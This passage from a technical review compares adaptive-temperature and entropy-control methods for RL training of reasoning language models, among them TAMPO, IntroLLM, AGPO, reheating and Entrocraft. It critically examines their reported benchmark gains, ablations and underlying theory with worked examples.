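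Two rollouts of 100 tokens, both sampled at τ = 1 from the three-token distribution used throughout, illustrate the problem. The correct rollout contains the first, second and third tokens 93, 6 and 1 times. It has an advantage of +1 and a best-fitting temperature of 0.88. The wrong rollout contains them 87, 11 and 2 times, and has an advantage of −1 and a best-fitting temperature of 1.14. The table gives the sparsemax weights, calculated from log-likelihoods averaged per token.

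| Candidate τ | Weight for the correct rollout | Weight for the wrong rollout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.085 | 0 | +0.085 |
| 0.9 | 0.127 | 0.113 | +0.014 |
| 1.0 | 0.123 | 0.127 | −0.004 |
| 1.1 | 0.114 | 0.132 | −0.018 |
| 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.111 | −0.057 |

The lowest candidate temperature scores highest, although it isn't the best fit for either rollout. Both curves contain the same normalising term, which cancels in the subtraction. Apart from the effect of the zero weight, this leaves a straight line in 1/τ, whose highest point is always at one end of the range. On this evidence alone, the next temperature would fall between 0.6 and 0.9. Real rollouts have different contexts, so the terms cancel only partly. Still, even if every rollout's curve has a single peak, the batch's curve may not have a sensible one.

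The last normalisation step adds to this because it always stretches the scores so that the worst candidate gets a probability of zero. Nearly equal scores therefore produce as uneven a distribution as widely different ones. When the rewards carry little information about temperature, noise determines which temperatures get higher probabilities.

The paper also defines the likelihood in two ways, as an average per token and as a sum over tokens. With a sum over thousands of tokens, sparsemax would usually give all the weight to a single candidate. Dang and colleagues say that neighbouring temperatures share the credit, which fits the average better.

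One of their measurements is hard to reconcile with the theory. In runs at a fixed temperature of 1.5, most rollouts had best-fitting temperatures well below 1.5, and in runs at 0.9, most had ones well above 0.9. They conclude that extreme temperatures make good rollouts less likely. But averaged over many samples, the temperature that produced them should fit at least as well as any other. For 1,000 tokens like those in the example, the typical error in the fitted temperature at τ = 1 is only about 0.04. A mismatch between the sampler and the distribution used for scoring could explain the pattern. For instance, if the trainer had already divided the logits by the sampling temperature, every rollout would appear to fit a value near 1.

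Even a perfect estimate of expected reward may not identify the best temperature for training, because the temperature that yields the most reward now may not be the one at which the model learns most. In the Skywork-OR1 comparison, the higher-temperature run was less accurate in the first steps but gained more in the end. Dang and colleagues correctly define the ideal objective as the model's performance after training, but optimising this directly takes too much compute. TAMPO instead uses a signal from the current batch.

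### TAMPO's results

Dang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 200 steps on a public set of mathematics problems, with responses of up to 6,000 tokens. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC23, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Training temperature | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 57.8 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 41.6 | 61.1 |
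| Fixed at 1.5 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Linear rise from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| TAMPO | 44.5 | 63.8 |

TAMPO beats the best baseline by 1.7 points in both columns, a small margin for these benchmarks. One AIME 2024 problem changes the score on that benchmark by 3.3 points and the average by 0.7. All the pass@1 scores on AIME and AMC23 correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that each model answered each problem once. More than half of TAMPO's pass@1 gain over the fixed temperature of 1.5 comes from Minerva, where it scored 27.9% against 22.8%. The run at 0.9 scored 26.1% there. Dang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

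The result also depends on TAMPO's own settings. With the weight of the newest batch in the moving average at 0.01 instead of 0.05, average pass@1 was 41.6%, no better than the fixed temperatures. At 0.10 it was 43.6%. The top-p threshold for drawing a temperature mattered as much:

| Top-p threshold for the temperature | Average pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43.0 |
| 0.7 (default) | 44.5 |
| 0.5 | 42.2 |
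| 0 (always the top candidate) | 40.9 |

The six configurations average 42.6%, the same as the fixed temperature of 1.5. Some of them were bound to be poor choices, but the default is the best of the six on the same benchmarks used to measure its advantage, and there were only three attempts at a fixed temperature.

The last row of the table is especially strong evidence against the claim that the scores identify good temperatures, because always choosing the top-scoring temperature gave the worst result. Dang and colleagues explain that the top two candidates may have almost equal scores, so always choosing the first reduces the variety of the rollouts. If so, random variation in temperature may account for part of TAMPO's benefit, since the model can't cancel it by rescaling its logits. Training with temperatures drawn uniformly from the ten candidates would test this explanation, but the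 paper includes no such run.

After the warm-up, the sampled temperature averaged around 1.3 and then gradually fell, with large swings from step to step. But the only baseline with a temperature schedule raises the temperature over time. Adding a baseline with a hand-set decline from 1.3, like the decay Kimi K2's developers chose, would show whether learning the temperature has any benefit beyond producing this downward trend.

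Dang and colleagues tested every model at a temperature of 1.0. As in Liao and colleagues' experiments, this makes models trained at higher temperatures less varied in testing, which tends to raise pass@1 and lower pass@8. The run whose temperature rose linearly to 1.5 followed this pattern, but the run at a constant 1.5 had the best pass@8 of the baselines, so the size of the effect is unclear.

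In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with TAMPO scored 76.1% in pass@1 and 79.7% in pass@8 on ECQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, compared with 75.1% and 78.9% when trained with GRPO.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* reports less favourable results for TAMPO. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks with eight answers per problem, TAMPO scored 28.3% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 38.8% with Qwen3-4B-Base, while a fixed temperature of 1.2 scored 29.4% and 39.6%. These runs used a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a smoothing value of 0.9. In Dang and colleagues' notation, that smoothing value would give the newest batch 90% of the weight, but these runs may have used the opposite convention. Because the settings differed from the original ones, this is not a clean failure to replicate, but it does suggest that TAMPO needs its own tuning.

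### A temperature for every token

The method in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* is called Introspective LLM, or IntroLLM. It adds a small two-layer network, the temperature head, to the end of the language model. Before each token, the head reads the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model also computes its logits. It outputs three values, which control two random choices:

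- The first value sets the probability of changing the temperature. If there is no change, the previous token's temperature carries over.
- If there is a change, the other two values define a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The sampler draws a number z from it and sets τ = 0.6 + 0.9z.

Each response starts at a temperature of 1.0. At the beginning of training, the head changes the temperature at half of the tokens and draws each new value uniformly between 0.6 and 1.5, so it tries the whole range before it has learned anything.

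The trainer stores the temperatures along with the tokens and then makes two GRPO updates. In the first, it holds the temperatures fixed and updates the language model with a matched ratio. In the second, it holds the tokens fixed and updates the head, treating the head's choices as actions with their own probabilities. Both updates use the same advantage for the whole response. Because the updates alternate, neither part has to adapt to a change in the other within the same update. The head's learning rate is 50 times the language model's.

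This design uses different temperatures for rollouts of the same prompt, so it avoids TAMPO's main weakness, which is having to infer what another temperature would have done. When choosing higher temperatures leads to better answers, those choices receive positive advantages and become more likely.

The reward is a noisy signal for learning the temperature because all the temperature changes in a response get the same credit. Responses in the GRPO baseline are about 650 tokens long, and a response of that length initially contains about 325 changes. The option to leave the temperature unchanged reduces this noise. In an ablation on AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH-500, a version that drew a new temperature at every token scored 37.8% with the 1.7B model and 47.9% with the 4B model, compared with 38.7% and 50.8% for the full method. A version that chose one temperature per prompt scored 35.9% and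 49.4%. A fixed temperature of 1.2 averaged 37.2% and 48.8% on the same benchmarks, so the per-token version scored below it with the 4B model and the per-prompt version did so with the 1.7B model.

### IntroLLM's scores and where it explores

In the main comparison, each model trained for four epochs on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per prompt. Each cell in the table lists average accuracy on six benchmarks, then pass@8 on three of them. The annealing baseline is the altered version of Yang and colleagues' schedule.

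| Training method | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7 / 57.7 | 37.6 / 68.0 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9 / 56.1 | 38.5 / 68.4 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4 / 59.6 | 39.6 / 68.2 |
| Annealing within a response | 29.4 / 59.7 | 39.7 / 68.8 |
| TAMPO | 28.3 / 59.4 | 38.8 / 69.2 |
| IntroLLM | 30.5 / 61.8 | 40.9 / 73.5 |

IntroLLM leads in every column. Its average accuracy is a little over one point higher with both models, and that consistency makes the advantage more credible than a single large gain would be. The 4.3-point lead in pass@8 with the 4B model is less solid than it looks, because over 90% of it comes from solving two more problems on AIME 2024 and two more on AMC23.

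Each method also kept its own temperature strategy for evaluation, so IntroLLM used its temperature head and the model trained at 0.6 presumably sampled at 0.6. The scores therefore combine the effects of better training and better decoding. Orly and colleagues found that much of the benefit of mixing temperatures at test time disappears when a single temperature is tuned to the number of attempts. Letting each baseline use its best temperature for eight attempts could narrow the gap in pass@8.

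Other researchers have trained decoding controls without changing the language model. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) gives a frozen model extra heads that predict temperature and top-p, and trains them with the usual next-token loss. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) trains a similar controller with rewards. Adding such a controller to a model trained with plain GRPO would show how much of IntroLLM's gain comes from decoding alone. Testing IntroLLM at a fixed temperature would show how much of the gain remains without the learned temperatures.

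Outside mathematics, the 1.7B model scored 37.8% on the coding test HumanEval, compared with 33.5% for GRPO at temperature 1.0 and 36.0% for TAMPO. With the 4B model, the lead over the next-best method was 0.6 points, equivalent to one of the test's 164 problems.

The head's median temperature rises steadily with problem difficulty, from level 1 to level 5 of MATH-500. Averaged over all problems, the temperature is higher early in a response and lower later, as in hand-set annealing. Within individual responses, however, it peaks several times, mostly where the reasoning changes direction, and is low during calculations and in the final answer. The tokens with the highest temperatures include "assume", "consider", "finding" and "different".

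These are plausible places to explore, but the pattern doesn't prove that exploring there causes the improvement. A useful control would keep each response's temperatures but shuffle their positions. IntroLLM's responses also became 30–40% longer than the baseline's during training, which may explain part of the gain.

During training, the average temperature rises, falls and then rises again near the end, whereas TAMPO's falls after the warm-up. The models, data and granularity differ, so the two patterns needn't match, but the results don't both support a particular schedule.

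### Cost and use

| | TAMPO | IntroLLM |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature covers | All rollouts in a training step | One token, or several if the head makes no change |
| Temperature depends on | Rewards from recent batches | The model's hidden state |
| Added parameters | None in the model | 0.122% for the 1.7B model |
| Training time | 9 h 54 min, about the same as GRPO | 3 h 29 min, compared with 3 h 5 min for GRPO |
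| Needed at inference | Nothing | The temperature head |
| Generation speed | Unchanged | 1.7% slower at 4,000 tokens, 4.6% at 24,000 |

TAMPO is easier to add to an existing pipeline, since the sampler still receives one number per batch, but users of the finished model have to choose a decoding temperature themselves. IntroLLM makes that choice for them, but the inference engine has to run the head before every token and pass its output to the sampler. The engine must also return each token's temperature, because the trainer needs it to compute a matched ratio.

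### Controllers that use rewards without learning a policy

A simpler approach is to measure the rewards and apply a formula. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, first sample a probe group for each prompt at τ = 1. From these answers they calculate an uncertainty score U, which is mainly the spread of the rewards plus the entropy of the final answers. The temperature for the actual rollouts is

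τ = 1 + 0.15·(U − Ū)

where Ū is a moving average of U. If the answers in a batch disagree by 0.3 nats more than usual, τ becomes 1.045. The adjustments are therefore mostly small, except at the beginning. Because Ū starts at zero, a constant U of 1 would set the temperature near 1.15 and let it drift down to about 1.05 over 20 steps.

This rule raises the temperature when answers disagree, whereas Liao and colleagues' rule raises it when the model becomes too certain. Disagreement often means that a group already contains both correct and wrong answers, so such a batch may not need more exploration.

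The experiment is nevertheless better controlled than those for the two learned methods. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with three random seeds, gave every method the same number of generated tokens, counting the probes, and used greedy decoding for the main scores. Adding the temperature rule to GRPO raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 45.0% to 46.3%. More than half of this gain came from one benchmark, SAT, and scores on two others fell slightly. When they added the rule to a version that also adapts the clipping range, all nine scores improved, by 1.4 points on average. The gain is notable because the probe answers never contribute to the gradient, so the method trains on far fewer rollouts for the same token budget.

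Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, tested a controller that adjusts the temperature using the share of mixed groups, meaning groups with both correct and wrong answers. Of the 16 prompts in each batch, 14 use the current temperature, one uses a temperature 0.1 higher and one uses a temperature 0.1 lower. When the share of mixed groups drops below 0.55, the controller moves the temperature by 0.05 towards whichever of the two test temperatures gives more of them. This share is closer to what GRPO needs than average reward is, but one prompt at each test temperature is very little evidence for choosing between them.

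Pan mainly studies training with an outdated sampler, which is common because generation is slow and engineers don't want it to wait for new weights. The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems and corrected the mismatch with truncated importance weights. When the sampler received new weights every 96 updates, the controller's final accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy reached with fixed temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0.

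With an interval of 192 updates, all three runs at a fixed temperature of 1.0 degraded severely, ending at 0.47 to 0.61. Runs at 0.8 stayed stable and ended at about 0.85. The controller raised the temperature to 1.05 in the second half of training, and accuracy collapsed to 0.19. Pan explains that hotter samples contain more low-probability tokens, on which the outdated sampler and the current model diverge faster. A controller that uses only rewards can fail to detect this drift. Pan added a safeguard that limits changes when the measured drift is large, but it never triggered before the collapse.

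## Restoring entropy without hotter rollouts

Two methods from 2026 change the policy rather than the sampling temperature. One flattens a collapsed model's output distribution before reinforcement learning resumes. The other discards some rollouts before an update so that training on the rest moves entropy towards a chosen level.

### Training a model to match its own hotter distribution

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, start with a model whose entropy has collapsed and train it to imitate itself at a higher temperature. The model generates answers at τ = 1. At each token, the trainer divides the logits by 1.2 to get a flatter distribution p, which acts as the teacher for the ordinary distribution q. The loss is the KL divergence between them, summed over the whole vocabulary:

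L = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v)/q(v) )

The trainer treats p as a constant, so the gradient on the logit of token v is q(v) − p(v). In the three-token example, p is 0.855, 0.125 and 0.020, so a step lowers the first logit and raises the other two, in proportion to 0.045, 0.035 and 0.010. The loss is lowest when every gap between logits has been divided by 1.2. The method uses no reward and no second model. SePT's self-training does the reverse, learning from colder samples and widening the gaps.

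The trainer rebuilds the teacher from the current model at every step, so the target keeps getting flatter and the method needs a stopping rule. Yang and colleagues apply this "reheating" once, after entropy has settled below 0.08 nats, and stop when it rises above 0.12. That took 6 steps for Qwen3-4B-Base and 15 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Ordinary training then resumes at τ = 1. When they kept reheating the 8B model, entropy rose sharply after step 16 and reached about 2.5 nats by step 31. The method can repair collapsed models but is unsafe for others. In a base model that had never collapsed, entropy rose from 0.8 to more than 7 nats in 17 steps.

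Teacher temperatures of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 produced almost identical entropy curves, so the amount of flattening depends mainly on when training stops. Accuracy on MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of science questions, stayed level throughout. Entropy rose slowly at first and then jumped. After the jump, sampled answers first departed from the model's most likely answer at around token 50, down from 57. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to reach unfamiliar contexts, where it was less certain of the next token.

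They also tried the KL divergence in the other direction and showed that its gradient matches that of an entropy bonus up to a constant factor. In the three-token example, the two versions push the logits in nearly the same direction. Reheating therefore differs from an entropy bonus mostly in timing. Reheating finishes before reinforcement learning resumes, whereas a bonus acts in every update, even on prompts whose rollouts all have zero advantage. Liao and colleagues blamed this for the bonus's poor results.

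### What changes when the entropy is in the weights

After reheating, the sampler and the loss both use τ = 1. The importance ratio therefore starts at 1 without a temperature correction, the clipping bounds keep their usual meaning, and the logged entropy is the entropy of the policy itself. Users who decode at τ = 1 also get the distribution that training optimised.

Yang and colleagues argue that hotter rollouts, by contrast, create a mismatch between the sampling distribution and the policy being optimised, which is true when the trainer computes the loss at τ = 1. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show that if the sampler is hotter than the policy, adding a positive constant to every advantage raises expected entropy, and adding a negative one lowers it. With a colder or truncated sampler, these effects reverse. In the three-token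 example, giving every rollout an advantage of +1 changes expected entropy by +0.033η at τ = 1.4 and −0.031η at τ = 0.6, where η is the learning rate.

Ordinary design choices can introduce such a constant. In Wang and colleagues' runs, leaving over-length answers out of the loss made the average advantage per token positive and, with truncated sampling, lowered the entropy of a 2-billion-parameter model. Counting those answers as failures made the average negative and, with the same sampling, raised the entropy. The difference in entropy between the two choices changed sign when they sampled at temperature 1.2 without truncation, and shrank to 2–4% of its size when the learner matched the sampler.

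A matched importance ratio also removes the mismatch, so by the earlier rescaling argument, reheating should have little advantage over hotter rollouts. The two methods also reach similar entropy levels. If entropy grows with the square of the temperature, as it did in the models discussed earlier, sampling at 1.2 raises it from 0.08 to about 0.115 nats, close to the level at which Yang and colleagues stop reheating.

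Reheating doesn't solve the problem of an outdated sampler, because a flatter policy also samples more low-probability tokens. Pan traced the collapse of hot, outdated rollouts to those tokens.

### Reheating against hotter rollouts

Yang and colleagues trained both models with DAPO until entropy collapsed, then compared ways to continue training. The table gives average accuracy and pass@8 over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

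| Method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 29.4 / 43.3 | 34.3 / 51.6 |
| DAPO with an entropy bonus | 29.9 / 44.0 | 35.4 / 49.8 |
| Rollouts at 1.2 after the collapse | 30.9 / 44.7 | 35.9 / 52.7 |
| Adaptive temperature, following TAMPO | 29.7 / 44.1 | 34.7 / 49.9 |
| Reheating, reversed KL divergence | 31.0 / 45.4 | 36.0 / 50.1 |
| Reheating | 31.5 / 46.1 | 36.6 / 54.7 |

Reheating has the best averages, but sampling at temperature 1.2 gives more than half of its accuracy gain over plain DAPO, and is only 0.6 points behind for the 4B model and 0.7 for the 8B model. Reheating's two-point lead in pass@8 for the 8B model comes almost entirely from three more AIME problems. All the tests used top-p sampling at 0.7, which removes many of the unlikely tokens that either method makes more probable, so they may understate differences in variety.

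The comparison does not include a tuned temperature schedule. Yang and colleagues chose 1.2 for the rollouts because the teacher used it, and they tested no other fixed value. The adaptive run is a second temperature baseline, but TAMPO's results depend heavily on its settings. A search like the one in Polaris might find a temperature that closes the gap. The experiment still suggests that a collapsed model benefits from added entropy, whether it comes from the sampler or the weights.

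Changing the sampling temperature also takes no extra training, whereas 15 steps of reheating took 4.3 hours for the 4B model and 5.7 hours for the 8B model, about 15–17% of the main run's time.

Reheating may be more useful when data are scarce. With only 2,048 training prompts, the 4B model's entropy fell below 0.04 nats under DAPO, and its reward began to decline after about 200 steps. The reheated model's reward showed no such decline. Yang and colleagues don't report a run with hotter rollouts in this setting.

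### Steering entropy by rejecting rollouts

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Entrocraft, which changes which rollouts enter the update. The trainer compares the policy's average entropy with a target range and keeps every rollout if entropy is within it. It drops all rollouts with a positive advantage if entropy is below the range, and all those with a negative advantage if entropy is above it. For example, if two of eight rollouts are correct and entropy is too low, the model trains only on the six wrong ones.

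The rule rests on a theorem about a single sampled token. When an update changes the token probabilities by small amounts δpᵢ, entropy changes by about −Σᵢ δpᵢ·log pᵢ. If token k gains δpₖ and the other tokens lose the same total, this becomes

ΔH ≈ −δpₖ · (log pₖ − L̄)

where L̄ is the average of log pᵢ over the other tokens, weighted by each one's share of the loss. A positive advantage raises pₖ, so entropy falls if token k was already more probable than this average. Models mostly sample tokens that they consider likely, so Li and colleagues conclude that positive advantages usually lower entropy and negative ones raise it. They checked on Qwen3-4B-Base that typical rollouts meet a similar condition for whole responses. Correct answers were also more probable than wrong ones, which they use to explain why entropy falls in GRPO even though its advantages average to zero. The covariance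 account leads to much the same explanation.

The theorem doesn't establish the average effect over a batch. In the three-token example, an advantage of +1 lowers entropy by 0.040η if the sampler drew the first token, but raises it by 0.37η for the second and 0.23η for the third. These effects cancel when weighted by how often the policy samples each token. If only the first token is correct, training on correct rollouts alone, with an advantage of +1, lowers expected entropy by 0.036η per sampled rollout. Training on wrong ones alone, with an advantage of −1, lowers it by the same amount, because making rare tokens rarer also sharpens the policy. Dropping the correct rollouts therefore wouldn't reverse the fall in entropy if the sampler matched the policy and the trainer made one small update per batch.

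Entropy nevertheless follows the chosen curve in the published runs, so this simple calculation must omit something important. One candidate is the number of updates per batch of rollouts, which Entrocraft's listed batch sizes imply is four. After the first update, the remaining rollouts in the batch come from an older policy. Wang and colleagues found that making four clipped updates per batch amplified the entropy drift from a truncated sampler sevenfold.

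If a mismatch of this kind drives Entrocraft's control, sampling rollouts at a higher temperature than the policy in the loss uses could weaken or reverse that control. *SCOPE-RL* deliberately uses this reversal, adding a few correct answers sampled at a high temperature when entropy is too low and correct answers sampled at a low temperature when it is too high. A team combining Entrocraft with a higher rollout temperature should first check whether the filter raises or lowers entropy.

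### Entrocraft's schedules and scores

Li and colleagues tested three entropy schedules on Qwen3-4B-Base with up to 440,000 mathematics questions. One schedule kept the target at 0.5. The other two lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, either linearly or along a cosine curve. Training with the fixed target became unstable after about 200,000 samples. Li and colleagues explain that as the model improves, wrong answers become scarce, so the updates meant to raise entropy depend on very few rollouts. Both declining schedules stayed stable, and the linear one did slightly better.

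Entrocraft lowers its entropy target by far more than the 10% that Liao and colleagues used, which suggests that low entropy late in training need not cause instability. However, Liao and colleagues controlled the entropy of the tempered samples, while Entrocraft controls the entropy of the policy.

The table compares the linear schedule with plain GRPO, a higher upper clipping bound, and Cui and colleagues' covariance-based clipping. Scores are average accuracy in percent.

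| Method | MATH-500, 100,000 samples | MATH-500, 400,000 samples | AIME 2025, 100,000 samples | AIME 2025, 400,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Higher upper bound | 76.0 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Covariance-based clipping | 76.5 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Entrocraft | 76.9 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

The lead over GRPO is clear, especially on AIME, but the lead over the clipping methods is smaller. After 300,000 samples, covariance-based clipping scored higher on MATH-500, at 79.7% to 79.3%.

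In a shorter comparison on three benchmarks, Entrocraft raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 47.2% to 53.5%. The gains for larger Qwen3 models were smaller, from 50.0% to 51.9% at 8B and from 54.1% to 55.3% at 14B. Li and colleagues emphasise that their 4B model beat an 8B model trained with GRPO. But it also beat the 8B model trained with Entrocraft, so the 4B run may have been unusually successful. They also claim a 50% improvement in pass@32 on AIME 2025, but their results table shows a rise from 40.0% to 46.7%, which means the model solved two more problems out of 30.

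None of these experiments includes a temperature baseline. They show that Entrocraft can outperform an entropy bonus and several changes to the loss, but not that it outperforms a good temperature schedule. A schedule could keep the entropy of the samples on the same declining line, but the underlying policy might still sharpen faster, as it did in Liao and colleagues' runs. A useful comparison would use a tuned schedule and report both runs' entropy at τ = 1 and at the sampling temperature.

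### Higher entropy on problems the model can't solve

Higher entropy does not guarantee new solutions. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. It then trained the model on these problems with plain GRPO, GRPO with an entropy bonus and KL penalty, and GRPO with a higher upper clipping bound. Both changes raised entropy, and the bonus made it explode early in training. Neither clearly increased the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

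Qu and colleagues suggest why looser clipping had this effect. When the model happens to find a correct answer, the update raises the probability of unusual tokens in it, such as "Wait" or "maybe", after which the text can continue in many ways. The model can't learn the rest of the solution in a few gradient steps, so the policy becomes less certain without becoming more accurate.

Qu and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 0.8 and did not vary it, so their results don't show that hotter rollouts would fail. But there would be the same shortage of correct answers at a higher temperature. If a rollout succeeds 0.5% of the time, a group of eight has a 4% chance of containing a correct answer. Even if a higher temperature doubled the success rate, that chance would rise to only 8%.

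Qu and colleagues made more progress by changing where rollouts start. They trained on the original problems and on copies that included a short opening from a human-written solution, which helped the model reach correct answers often enough to learn from them. Pass@16 on the hard problems rose to 42.5%, compared with 32.9% after training without these openings.
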